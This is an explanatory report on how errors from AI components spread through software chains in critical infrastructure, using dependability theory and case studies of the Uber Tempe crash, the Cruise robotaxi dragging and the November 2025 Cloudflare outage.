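# Unreliable AI components in critical civil infrastructure: how their errors spread through software and how the harm is limited

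## How an error travels along a chain of software calls

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose loss would quickly harm public safety or daily life, such as power, water, transport, communications and emergency services. Software now runs much of it, usually through many programs that call one another. At a water utility, a forecasting program may pass its figures to a scheduler, which passes a plan to a controller, which opens a valve. Some of these programs contain an AI model that is sometimes wrong. How much a wrong answer harms the public depends on the programs, devices and people that act on it.

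The US Critical Infrastructures Protection Act of 2001 defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets, physical or virtual, whose incapacity or destruction would have "a debilitating impact" on the nation's security, economy or public health and safety. That definition is still law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) coordinates federal work on sixteen critical infrastructure sectors. Its *Critical Infrastructure Sectors* lists information technology and communications beside dams, energy, emergency services, transport and water. A software service that other sectors rely on can therefore be critical. The Congressional Research Service also describes a shift in federal policy from protecting individual assets towards keeping functions such as electricity supply going while some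 assets are under stress. This focus on functions suits software because an error in one program often does its damage elsewhere.

An AI component is a part of a larger system that produces its output with a model fitted to data rather than with hand-written rules. A program that predicts tomorrow's demand from ten years of meter readings is an AI component, and so is a language model that drafts a repair order, but a program that follows a rule to shut a valve when the water reaches three metres is not. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from nine agencies in seven countries, describes where AI components are typically used. Predictive models run mostly in or near operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and generators. Some local controllers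 already run small pre-trained models that flag abnormal readings. Large language models, which generate text in reply to a written prompt, are typically used in the business offices, sometimes on data that the plant exports.

A call chain is a sequence of programs, devices or people in which each acts on the output of the one before it. The water utility's chain runs from the meters through the demand model, the scheduler and the controller to the pumps, and a human operator may be at any point along it.

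### From fault to failure

In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues distinguished between failures, errors and faults, which people often mix up in everyday speech. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of the error, or what investigators judge to be its cause.

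Suppose that the utility's demand model was trained on readings in which a leaking main looked like heavy consumption. The fitted model contains a fault, which stays dormant until an input activates it. On a hot day this happens, and an inflated figure, which is an error, appears in the model's working memory. Once the model passes that figure to the scheduler, the model has failed, although the utility has not. The figure is an external fault for the scheduler and produces an error in the pumping plan. The sequence then repeats from there and may end with an overflowing tank. Laprie, in *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, calls the links activation (fault to error), propagation (error to failure) and causation (one part's failure to the next part's fault).

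People who build models usually call any wrong output an error. In the 2004 terminology, a wrong output is both a failure of the component and an error in the larger system. The two usages are compatible as long as it is clear which system is being discussed.

Many errors never cause the whole system to fail. The scheduler may overwrite the bad figure with a fresh forecast before any pump starts, or may never use it. Engineers may have installed a float switch that cuts the pumps when the tank is full, which Avižienis and colleagues would class as protective redundancy. They also recognize unintentional redundancy, such as a tank whose spare capacity absorbs an hour of incorrect pumping although nobody sized it for that purpose. People can easily mistake this spare capacity for a deliberate safeguard, and can lose it by fitting a smaller tank.

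They define trust as accepted dependence, and measure program A's "perhaps unthinking or unwilling" trust in program B by the extent to which A lacks any means of tolerating B's failures. By that measure, a scheduler with no check on the forecast trusts the model completely, whatever its engineers think of the model.

### The forms in which an error arrives

The next program's options for handling an error depend on the form the error takes. The table uses the demand forecast as an example.

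| Form | What the scheduler receives | What can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed | A demand of minus 40 litres, or a word where a number belongs | A check of format, size or range |
| Plausible but wrong | 9 million litres, when the district will use 6 million | An independent estimate, or the meters the next day |
| Late | The right forecast, twenty minutes after the pumps had to start | A time stamp and a deadline |
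| Missing | Nothing | A timer that runs out |
| Correct, later withdrawn | A sound forecast, which the model replaces when a factory cancels its night shift | A recall notice, if the scheduler can still act on it |

Avižienis and colleagues sort failures by content (the information is wrong), by timing (it comes early or late) and by halting, with silence as a special case. A withdrawn output is hard to classify this way, because the service was correct when the component delivered it. Withdrawn outputs cause errors when other programs keep using stored copies. For example, if a traffic model reports a closed road and retracts the report ten minutes later, a dispatch program that stored the first message may keep sending ambulances on a longer route.

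The taxonomy also separates signalled failures, which come with a warning, from unsignalled ones. A timer can easily turn a missing forecast into a signalled failure. A plausible but wrong forecast normally arrives without a warning, on time and in the same format as a correct one. The detecting mechanism can also fail, either by missing a real failure or by raising a false alarm. When several users draw on one service, they may receive different versions of it, which Avižienis and colleagues call an inconsistent failure. For example, a dispatcher's screen may show a road as open while the driver's navigation shows it as closed.

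### Error permeability

Given that an error has reached a program, how likely is it to come out at the other end? Hiller, Jhumka and Suri, in *An Approach for Analysing the Propagation of Data Errors in Software*, proposed a measure for this in 2001. The error permeability of a software module, for a given input *i* and output *k*, is a conditional probability:

*P(i→k) = Pr(error in output k | error in input i)*

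A permeability of 0 means that errors in that input never affect that output, and a value of 1 means that they always do. The measure doesn't include how often errors arrive, so engineers can estimate it without knowing the upstream error rate, but it does depend on the module's workload and the type of error. A permeability of 0 doesn't show that the module is free of errors, because an error may remain in its internal state without affecting the output.

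To estimate the values, the three researchers used the control software of a system that stops aircraft on short runways and carriers by braking a cable. They ran it on a desktop computer with a simulated aircraft and recorded a reference run without errors. In each later run, they flipped one bit in one input signal. Each signal received 4,000 flips, one for each combination of 16 bit positions, 10 moments and 25 pairings of aircraft mass and speed. The permeability is the fraction of these runs in which the output deviated from the reference.

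Multiplying the permeabilities along a path gives an estimate of the probability that an error travels the whole path. One path in that system leads from a rotation sensor's pulse counter to the brake valve. An error in the counter reached the running pulse total with probability 0.480. From there it reached the calculated pressure target with probability 0.477, then the regulator's output with probability 0.884, and finally the valve's hardware register with probability 0.860. The product is 0.174, so by this estimate about 17 in 100 errors in the counter would travel the whole path.

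The product depends on the assumption that a module responds to errors from other modules as it does to flipped bits. Hiller and colleagues measured every module by flipping bits at its own inputs, but an error that has already passed through one module may look quite different when it reaches the next. The assumption does less harm when the figures are used to rank modules and signals, which is mainly how they present them. Their definition applies easily to AI components, but their numbers do not, because a mistaken forecast is not much like a flipped bit.

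Their most practical finding was about where to put a check. They had earlier built a check that caught errors in the measured brake pressure with very high probability, but the new experiment showed that errors in the pressure sensor's input never reached that signal (a permeability of zero). The pressure target and the regulator's output lay on all thirteen paths along which errors could reach the valve, so a weaker check on one of them would be worth more than an excellent one on the measured pressure. A follow-up by Hiller, Jhumka and Suri, *On the Placement of Software Mechanisms for Detection of Data Errors*, reported that checks placed by propagation analysis can take less memory and running time than checks placed by experience and rules of thumb. Their first measure had blurred the difference between the modules that errors are most likely to reach and the modules whose errors do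 the most damage. *EPIC* (Hiller, Jhumka and Suri, 2004) separated the two, and a designer with money for only one safeguard needs to know both.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a model answers 1,000,000 calls a day and gets 2% of them, or 20,000, wrong. Of these wrong answers, 1,000 are malformed and 19,000 are plausible. The next step is a range check, followed by human review.

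| | Malformed | Plausible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers from the model | 1,000 | 19,000 | 20,000 |
| Stopped by the range check (90% and 10%) | 900 | 1,900 | 2,800 |
| Passed on | 100 | 17,100 | 17,200 |
| Left after a reviewer who catches half | 50 | 8,550 | 8,600 |

The check lets through 0.10 of the malformed answers and 0.90 of the plausible ones, so its permeability for this mixture is 0.86. The reviewer's permeability is 0.5. Together they let through 0.43 of the 20,000 answers, or 8,600.

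A check stops only the kind of error it tests for. The vendor of this range check could truthfully advertise a 90% success rate against malformed output, yet the check stops only 14% of all wrong answers. Making it perfect against malformed output would stop another 100 errors a day. Raising its success rate against plausible wrong answers from 10% to 20% would stop another 1,900, but that requires a different test, which compares the answer with another source of knowledge about the world. A safeguard's success rate therefore means little without knowing which kinds of error it was tested on.

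One generous assumption in the example is that the range check never rejects a correct answer. If it wrongly rejected 1% of the 980,000 correct answers, it would raise 9,800 false alarms a day against 2,800 real catches, and the people handling the alarms would soon assume that any given alarm was false. CISA lists alarm errors from AI among the risks to industrial plants because they distract operators and may lead to further human error.

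It is also generous to assume that the reviewer reads every answer. After the check, 997,200 answers remain, both right and wrong. At ten seconds each, reading them would take 2,770 hours, or about 346 people working eight-hour shifts every day. If the reviewer instead reads a random one in a hundred and again catches half of the errors in that sample, 86 wrong answers are stopped and 17,114 go through. Escalation, which means passing a decision from software to a person, works only if an earlier step selects the right cases.

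The multiplication also assumes that the reviewer catches half of the errors the check missed, which is a stronger claim than catching half of all errors. A reviewer working alone might catch 10,000 of the original 20,000 errors, including all 2,800 that the range check stops. After the check, this reviewer would find only the other 7,200, and 10,000 errors would get through, the same number as without the check. The check would save the reviewer some time but would not protect the public any better. The same question of overlap arises when one model feeds another over many steps, or when several models vote on an answer.

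### Why learned components are hard to contain

Ordinary programs can also return wrong figures, and engineers have long experience in containing such errors. They write down what a program should do, test it against that description and put limits on it. Each of these steps is harder with a model fitted to data.

The first thing a machine learning component lacks is a full description of correct behaviour. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015), drawing on Google engineers' experience with live systems, observed that developers need machine learning in exactly the cases where they cannot express the desired behaviour in software logic without relying on outside data. A water utility, for example, needs a model to forecast tomorrow's demand because nobody can write the complete rule for it. A failure is a departure from correct service,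 so without a full specification, operators may not be able to tell that a forecast was a failure until they see the actual demand. A range check still works because it tests a property that people can state in advance, but that property is only a small part of what makes a forecast correct.

Inputs change as well. CISA warns of model drift, the loss of accuracy when a model receives data that its training did not represent, and says that changes to the production process can also affect a model. Correcting an input can make results worse too. Sculley and colleagues describe a model that has fitted itself to a badly calibrated input signal, so its results suddenly shift when the signal's owner corrects the calibration without announcing it. At the water utility, the forecast could get worse after a technician repaired a flow meter that had read 5% high for years. Sculley and colleagues call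 this problem "Changing Anything Changes Everything", because a change in one input may alter the weight that the model gives to all the others. The tests that a model passed last year are therefore weaker evidence about it today than the same tests would be for a fixed rule under fixed conditions.

Many models return a confidence score with each answer, and a system can use that score to choose which answers a person reviews. A score of 0.9 is informative if about nine in ten answers with that score are right. Training a model does not guarantee this match, and a match that held on the training data can fail when the inputs change. Suppose the system in the worked example sends the reviewer only answers that score below 0.9, and 15,000 of the 19,000 plausible errors score higher. The reviewer never sees those 15,000 errors. Language models can also produce false answers that are fluent and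 contain no visible sign of the error.

The problem most specific to call chains is undeclared consumers, a term Sculley and colleagues use for systems that rely on a model's predictions without the knowledge of the team that runs it. This can happen whenever a team publishes predictions or writes them to a log that others can read. According to the paper, engineers working against a deadline will use the most convenient signal unless something prevents them. Suppose a city builds a congestion model to time its traffic lights, where an error delays drivers by a minute. A year later, the ambulance service's routing program starts using its predictions. The model's makers still test it only to the standard that traffic lights require, and they warn only the traffic department when they change it.

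The paper also recommends sending a failing model's alerts to every downstream system that uses its output, but an undeclared user would not be on the list. It suggests access restrictions and formal service agreements so that nobody can read the output without registering. It also proposes action limits, which are broad caps on what a system may do before an alarm calls in a person. These caps protect even against errors from an undeclared source. All of this rests on the judgement of experienced practitioners more than ten years ago. The paper does not measure how often undeclared use occurs or how much harm it does, and its examples come from web advertising, spam filtering and similar work rather than from power or water. However, undeclared use requires only a readable output and a hurried engineer, and infrastructure operators have both, so it can happen there too.

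### What a system does after it detects a failure

When a program detects that a component has failed, it needs a fallback, a simpler behaviour to use instead. Three fallbacks are common.

To fail open is to carry on without the component. If the model that meters traffic onto a motorway stops responding, the ramp signals can switch off and let cars merge freely. To fail closed is to stop: a waterworks that loses its chlorine reading can halt the dosing pump. To fail stale is to carry on with the last good data, as when a grid operator's program keeps using the previous wind forecast because the new one has not arrived. (Electricians use "open" the other way round, since an open breaker carries no current.)

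None of the three is safe in itself. Halting the dosing pump prevents an overdose, but if the water keeps flowing, it goes out untreated. An old wind forecast is harmless for a quarter of an hour but misleading once a storm front arrives. Cloudflare, which carries and protects web traffic, describes its repairs after two global outages in *Code Orange* (2026). Its systems now use the last known good configuration where they can. Where they cannot, engineers have decided case by case whether to fail open or closed, depending on whether reduced service is better than no service. That choice is mostly commercial for a website, but for a pump or a level crossing somebody has to work out which state hurts people, and the answer may differ between day and night.

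All three choices apply only after the system detects a failure. Cloudflare's example is a malformed data file that its system cannot read. A readable file with wrong contents would not trigger a fallback at that step, so another safeguard would have to detect its effects. This could be a runtime monitor, a program that checks a component's behaviour during operation.

Backups help only as far as they are separate. In a common-cause failure, several supposedly separate parts fail for the same reason. For example, a city may run two emergency call centres in different buildings, each able to take over from the other, but both may look up callers' locations in the same mapping service. If the service returns wrong addresses, both centres send crews to the wrong street. Avižienis and colleagues add that faults with a common cause generally produce similar errors, which the detection mechanism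 in use cannot tell apart. Comparing the two centres' addresses would therefore show no discrepancy. With AI components, the shared cause can be hard to see on a diagram because two models from different suppliers may have been trained on the same flawed records. Two checks that each miss 10% of errors together miss 1% if they are independent, but 10% if they miss the same errors.

A fault's blast radius is how much of a system it can affect. If an electricity company sends new relay settings to all 400 of its substations overnight, a bad setting has a blast radius of 400, which the company could limit to four at first by updating four substations and waiting a week. Cloudflare limits the blast radius of changes to Workers, its service for running customers' code, by running separate copies for different groups of customers and updating the non-paying group first. The company says a change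 that broke traffic would now affect a small percentage of non-paying customers before software detected the fault and reversed the change. Cloudflare has the most to gain from this forecast being true, but the reasoning is sound for faults that appear quickly. Staged release does less against a fault that stays dormant. If the four substations run the new settings through a calm week in July, and the error appears only under the load of a winter storm, all 400 will have the bad setting by the time anyone finds out.

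## Two driving-software crashes, in Tempe in 2018 and San Francisco in 2023

A self-driving car runs a complete call chain on board, from the sensors to the brakes, many times a second. Investigators have reconstructed two serious crashes from data the cars recorded. In Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman whom another car had knocked into its path. The taxi stopped, then started again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

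The main evidence on Tempe is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* adds detail on the software. The evidence on San Francisco is less independent because it comes from two firms that worked for Cruise. The engineering firm Exponent analysed the technical cause, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission. Much of Exponent's analysis is redacted, and Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) notes that Exponent has a reputation for working with defendants.

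### From sensors to brakes

Uber's car had a lidar (which measures distance with laser light), eight radars and a ring of cameras. Perception software combined their readings into a list of objects, each with a position and, where possible, a speed. It also labeled each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other".

Prediction software then estimated where each object would go from its label and its tracking history. The label supplied a goal. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane would normally be expected to continue along that lane. The tracking history, a record of where the sensors had already detected the object, showed how it had been moving. A planner compared the predicted paths with the car's route and changed the car's planned motion where they crossed. Finally, the plan became commands to the steering, throttle and brakes, within limits that engineers had set.

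Cruise's taxi used the same sequence of perception, prediction and planning. Its prediction step was a deep-learning model, which is an AI component as this report uses the term. The NTSB does not specify which parts of Uber's software used machine learning, but it cites the reliance on machine learning as one reason to expect errors from a system still in development.

Each step in the driving software passes on far less information than it receives. The planner receives a label, a position and a predicted path for an object instead of the original laser reflections. A wrong label has the same format as a right one, so most of the errors in these two crashes were plausible.

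### Tempe: 5.6 seconds of changing labels

The Uber car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving north at night on a lit road with a 45 mph limit. The woman was crossing where there was no crosswalk, from the median on the car's left towards the right side of the road. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The NTSB reconstructed how the software responded to her after that.

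| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
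| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; an alarm sounds and a gentle slowdown begins |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | The operator turns the wheel |

The software never labelled the woman as a pedestrian. The wrong labels did harm mainly because the next step, the prediction software, stopped using an object's tracking history whenever its label changed. Each time, it treated her as a new object, with no earlier positions from which to measure her direction. In terms of error permeability, this step let every change of label affect the predicted path.

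When a label did last for a moment, it led to a wrong prediction. The software expected a vehicle or bicycle in the left lane to travel along that lane, so it predicted that the woman would do the same and stay clear of the car. It assigned no goal to an "other" object and treated it as stationary. That is why, 1.5 seconds before impact, the car planned to pass to the right of what seemed to be a motionless object partly in its lane. This plan would have been reasonable for a fallen box, but the woman was walking to the right, and 0.3 seconds later she was fully in the car's path.

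A correct label would not have fully solved the problem, because Uber's software assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only when they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict a crossing from a person's observed movement, but only while the label stayed "pedestrian" from one reading to the next.

Uber knew that people crossed the road outside crosswalks. Its test drivers told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians, and their training included motorized dummies that moved into the road. The company had in effect left this hazard to the human operator. Its fleet had driven the same route about 50,000 times before the crash, which shows how long a fault can stay dormant.

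### The braking rules

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software finally predicted correctly that the woman would be in the car's path, although it still mislabeled her. The outcome then depended on the rules for braking.

Uber's engineers had defined an emergency as a situation that called for a deceleration above 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), about 0.71 times the acceleration of gravity, or for a change in deceleration faster than 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³). When the software detected an emergency, it held back its planned braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". During that second the software would check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator would take over. If the danger remained, the software braked up to its limits only if this would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and began to slow gently, even if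 braking harder would have made the impact less severe.

The delay was meant to guard against false alarms. A test car that brakes hard for a shadow endangers whoever is behind it. Uber had some reason to worry about this, because in 25 of the fleet's 37 earlier crashes and incidents another vehicle had run into the back of the test car. The records do not show how many of those followed needless braking.

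Without the rules, the car could have stopped in time or hit her much more slowly, according to a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures. The car was about 73 feet from the point of impact when the delay began. Tempe police determined that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, where g is the acceleration of gravity. At that rate, it would have stopped from 43.2 mph in about 68 feet. Even if the brakes had taken a fifth of a second to grip, the car would have hit her at about 14 mph instead of 39.

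Removing the delay alone would have achieved much less. With the increase in deceleration still limited to 5 m/s³, the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², which was more time than it had, and it would still have been doing about 35 mph when it reached her. After the crash, Uber dropped the delay, raised the limit to 20 m/s³ and allowed emergency braking even when it could only soften an impact. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, so this is weak evidence of how the new rules would work at 45 mph.

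### The operator and the factory brakes

Two other safeguards could have acted even if the software labeled the object incorrectly. One was the operator in the driver's seat, who was supposed to watch the road with her hands near the wheel and her foot over the brake. The software did not warn her when the one-second delay began, and the alarm sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact. According to research Exponent reviewed for its work on the San Francisco crash, drivers take about 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond to a hazard they expect, and 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected one at night. Both times are longer than one second, so the delay could help only an operator who had already noticed the danger.

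The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put it. She last looked down six seconds before the impact, for about five seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and respond, and it named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's lax oversight of testing.

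Uber had also made its human safeguard weaker than it needed to be. A camera filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. In autumn 2017 the company cut the crew from two people per car to one, partly to run more cars. The NTSB blames the operator's distraction on automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. According to research it cites, people are worse at noticing failures in systems that fail rarely. Better driving software can therefore make the operator a less reliable backup unless something else keeps them alert.

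The second safeguard was the Volvo's emergency braking, a factory system that could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber's software switched it off whenever the car drove itself. Uber's radar and Volvo's used the same frequencies and might have interfered with each other, and the brake unit had no rule for which command to follow if the two systems conflicted.

Volvo simulated the crash with this system switched on, using 20 variations of the woman's speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 of them, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, and the system's stated range for pedestrians ended at 43 mph, roughly the car's speed in its last two seconds. A closed-course test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, gives the result some independent support. In it, a standard 2017 XC90 driven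 at the same speed towards a moving dummy with a bicycle either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

In Volvo's simulations, the factory system began to brake 1.4 seconds before the impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognized the emergency. Its main advantage was that it could brake hard immediately, even if this would only soften the impact. This is a simple case of a trusted controller overruling a more complicated one, and the two don't have to agree about what is in the road.

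The prediction step was the earliest place to stop the error. If the software had kept the woman's past positions when her label changed, it would have had several seconds of evidence that something was crossing the road. Uber made this change after the crash, and in its simulation of the revised software, the car braked more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The simulation does not prove that keeping the past positions would have been enough, because the new software also labelled her correctly and allowed for pedestrians away from crosswalks. Volvo's simulation gives clearer evidence about the braking step because it tested the effect of a single system that was already in the car.

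Uber stopped its road tests the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there a week later. Tests resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with two people in each car and the Volvo brakes switched on. Uber had disabled those brakes because they conflicted with its own system. It resolved the conflict by changing the frequency of its radars and working out with Volvo which system's braking command should take priority. In December 2020, Uber agreed to sell the division to Aurora, another developer of self-driving vehicles.

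### San Francisco: the first impact

Cruise's taxi had no operator on board. Its perception software worked well at first, detecting the woman 38.3 seconds before the taxi hit her, correctly labelling her as a pedestrian and tracking her across two crosswalks. She entered the second crosswalk against the signal, passed in front of the taxi's lane and paused in the next lane. A human-driven Nissan travelling beside the taxi struck her there at about 21.7 mph, carried her briefly and then threw her to the right. She landed in front of the taxi 0.78 seconds before it reached her. The taxi began to brake a quarter of a second before impact and hit her at 18.6 mph.

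Experts disagree on whether the taxi could have avoided this first impact. Exponent concluded that the taxi might not have avoided it even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have failed too. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that the taxi had several ways to avoid it. The software had one undisputed gap. It predicted separate paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian and checked whether either would cross the taxi's route, but did not consider that the two might hit each other.

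Exponent's timings are also hard to reconcile with its conclusion. It calculated that the taxi could have stopped before hitting the woman if it had called for braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact. The Nissan struck her 2.9 seconds before the taxi did, which left about 2.1 seconds to react. That is too short for many human drivers, but a computer already tracking both the car and the pedestrian could have reacted well within that time. The redacted passages may contain a reason why this was harder than it looks.

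### How a safety manoeuvre dragged the pedestrian

The taxi stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, with the woman underneath it. Exponent judged that an alert human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

After a collision, a program in Cruise's cars estimated how severe the impact was, what kind of object the car had hit, and whether the contact was at the front, the rear or a side. It used these estimates to choose a manoeuvre, such as an emergency stop or an "outermost lane stop", in which the car moves out of active traffic before it parks.

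The program used a wrong estimate of the woman's position to locate the impact, so it classified the collision as a side impact and selected the outermost lane stop. Exponent called this classification the root cause of the taxi's movement after its first stop.

A second error then allowed the manoeuvre to go ahead. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, where an outermost lane stop is supposed to end, but the edge of that lane was mislabelled on its stored map, so the software rejected the position as a place to stop. With a correct map, the taxi would have stayed where it was despite the wrong diagnosis.

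Instead, the car drove forward about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, with the woman trapped underneath. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a camera on the car's left side throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but did not label or track them.

A fault check on the taxi's own wheels finally stopped it. The traction control system registered an event 3.8 seconds after the impact, because the woman's body was resisting the car's movement. The left rear wheel had also been turning at a different rate from the others. After another two seconds, the mismatch was large enough for the software to diagnose a fault in the car and order an immediate stop. This check worked because it did not depend on recognizing a person, but it reacted too slowly to prevent her from being dragged.

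The taxi pulled over to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a reasonably safe state such as standing still away from traffic. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) attributes the dragging to this manoeuvre, which was designed to improve safety but went wrong because the car did not detect the person beneath it. Pulling over suits a car that another vehicle has clipped from the side. But the software chose this fallback based on a diagnosis made within moments of the crash, when the person was too close to track properly.

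A different design would therefore have stopped the error at the choice of manoeuvre. Cruise could have prevented the car from moving any further after contact with anything other than a vehicle, whichever side the contact was on. Its collision program already made the distinction this rule needs, because it treated every object that was not a vehicle as a possible person, including objects it could not identify. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* suggests a similar safeguard, in which a car that has hit a pedestrian waits for a remote employee's confirmation before it moves.

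Escalation could have worked here only if the car had stayed still until somebody answered. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* suggests that Cruise's remote assistants knew about the dragging almost immediately. But the taxi was moving again within about two seconds of its first stop, so nobody had time to look at the video and send a command.

In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in its driverless cars. According to the recall notice, the collision detection system could make a car pull over when it should have stayed put. The new software was meant to keep the car stationary after a crash of this kind. The update changed how the car chose a manoeuvre, which is consistent with Exponent's account of the cause.

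The Quinn Emanuel report found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. Cruise's representatives meant to disclose it by playing a video and did not describe it in words. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the footage clearly. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to operate driverless cars on 24 October, partly because of this omission, as Cruise acknowledged in a statement.

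Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Would a better perception model have been enough?

The obvious response to both crashes is to ask for a more accurate perception model, and in Tempe a perfect one would probably have prevented the crash. If the software had consistently classified the woman as a pedestrian from the first detection onward, it would have kept her tracking history and could have predicted from her movement that she would cross. The car would then have had time to brake normally, long before its emergency rules applied.

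A more accurate model might still have failed, because the software discarded an object's tracking history whenever its label changed. Suppose that the software updates its labels ten times a second, and that an improved model gives the right label in 99 updates out of 100. If its mistakes are independent, there is still an 18% chance that it gets at least one label wrong, and so loses the history, in any two-second period. Changing the rule removes this weakness without any improvement in the model. The NTSB reasoned similarly, calling object identification a challenging task for any automated driving system and criticizing Uber for not adding enough other safeguards.

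Better perception also cannot help when no sensor could have detected the hazard sooner. A child who runs out from behind a parked van may leave the car one second to react, however good its model is, and Uber's car would have suppressed braking for that second.

The case for better perception labels is even weaker in San Francisco. The taxi's software had labelled the woman correctly for more than half a minute. Its labels became intermittent after the Nissan hit her, but Exponent found that this made no difference to what the car did after the collision, because the software responded the same way to an unidentified object and a pedestrian. A more accurate estimate of her position would have helped, because it could have led to the right diagnosis. A correct map would also have helped, but the map is separate from the perception model.

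Rules that compensate for a weak model can cause problems of their own. A car that brakes hard on weak evidence will sometimes brake unnecessarily, and one that waits for a human to check before it moves can block a street, as Waymo's stalled robotaxis did during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025. Neither problem was a good reason for the taxi to move in this case, because it had just hit something that might be a person and was already at the side of the road.

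## The Cloudflare outage of November 2025, triggered by a model's input file

On 18 November 2025, an error in the data supplied to one AI model made websites fail around the world for about three hours. In the Tempe and San Francisco crashes, by contrast, errors spread from step to step within a single car. Cloudflare uses the model to recognize automated visitors. The error arose in the system that prepares the model's input file, not in the model's predictions, and the software that read the file crashed instead of using an older copy.

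Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors. It stores copies of a site's pages in data centres near its readers and blocks attacks before they reach the site's own servers. The network spans 330 cities and carries a fifth of the world's internet traffic, according to La Nación's *Cloudflare tiene problemas de funcionamiento que afectan a media internet*. The outage hit ChatGPT, Claude, Uber, Zoom and X, among others, according to The Pragmatic Engineer. ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring business owned by Cisco, notes in *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025) that an office could lose its email, project planner and customer records at the same moment, although the three seem unrelated. ThousandEyes measured the outage from outside, and the account of what happened inside Cloudflare's network comes only from Cloudflare.

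### The bot score in the path of a request

In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince (2025), described the path of a web request on the day of the outage. A request first reaches the software that handles the encrypted connection. It then goes to the core proxy, a program that applies each customer's security and performance settings. A third program fetches the page from a stored copy or from the customer's server.

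One module of the core proxy, Bot Management, runs a machine learning model that scores every request. A low score means the request probably comes from a program rather than a person. Customers write their own rules for using the score. For example, a ticket seller might block requests that score below 30, while a newspaper might only record the scores.

The model also needs a list of features, which are the traits of a request it uses to make its prediction. Cloudflare's systems rebuilt this list, called the feature file, every five minutes and sent it to every machine in the network, because bot operators change their tactics quickly. A new file could therefore affect requests anywhere in the world within minutes, without any person having looked at it.

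### From a permission change to failed requests

At 11:05 UTC, Cloudflare changed the permissions on a ClickHouse database cluster to improve security and reliability. Queries would run under each user's own account instead of a shared one, so that one user's bad query could not harm the others.

Users query the cluster's data through tables in a database called "default", while the data is stored in underlying tables in a database called "r0". Before the change, a user who listed a table's columns saw only those in "default". Afterwards, the list also included the columns in "r0".

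The program that built the feature file depended on the old behaviour. Its query specified a table but not a database, and the program turned each column in the response into a feature. After the change, it received duplicate columns. Nobody had edited the query, and it raised no error because the longer list was a correct response. The case resembles the undeclared consumers that Sculley and colleagues describe, because one team changed access rights and another team's program was using the columns those rights made visible as data.

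The model used about 60 features. The Bot Management module accepted at most 200, because it reserves memory for them in advance, and the new file exceeded that limit. Prince writes that the file doubled in size, but the number of features must have more than tripled, because doubling would have given only about 120 and the file would have passed the check. The model would then have scored traffic on duplicated inputs, and the result might have been plausible but wrong scores instead of a crash.

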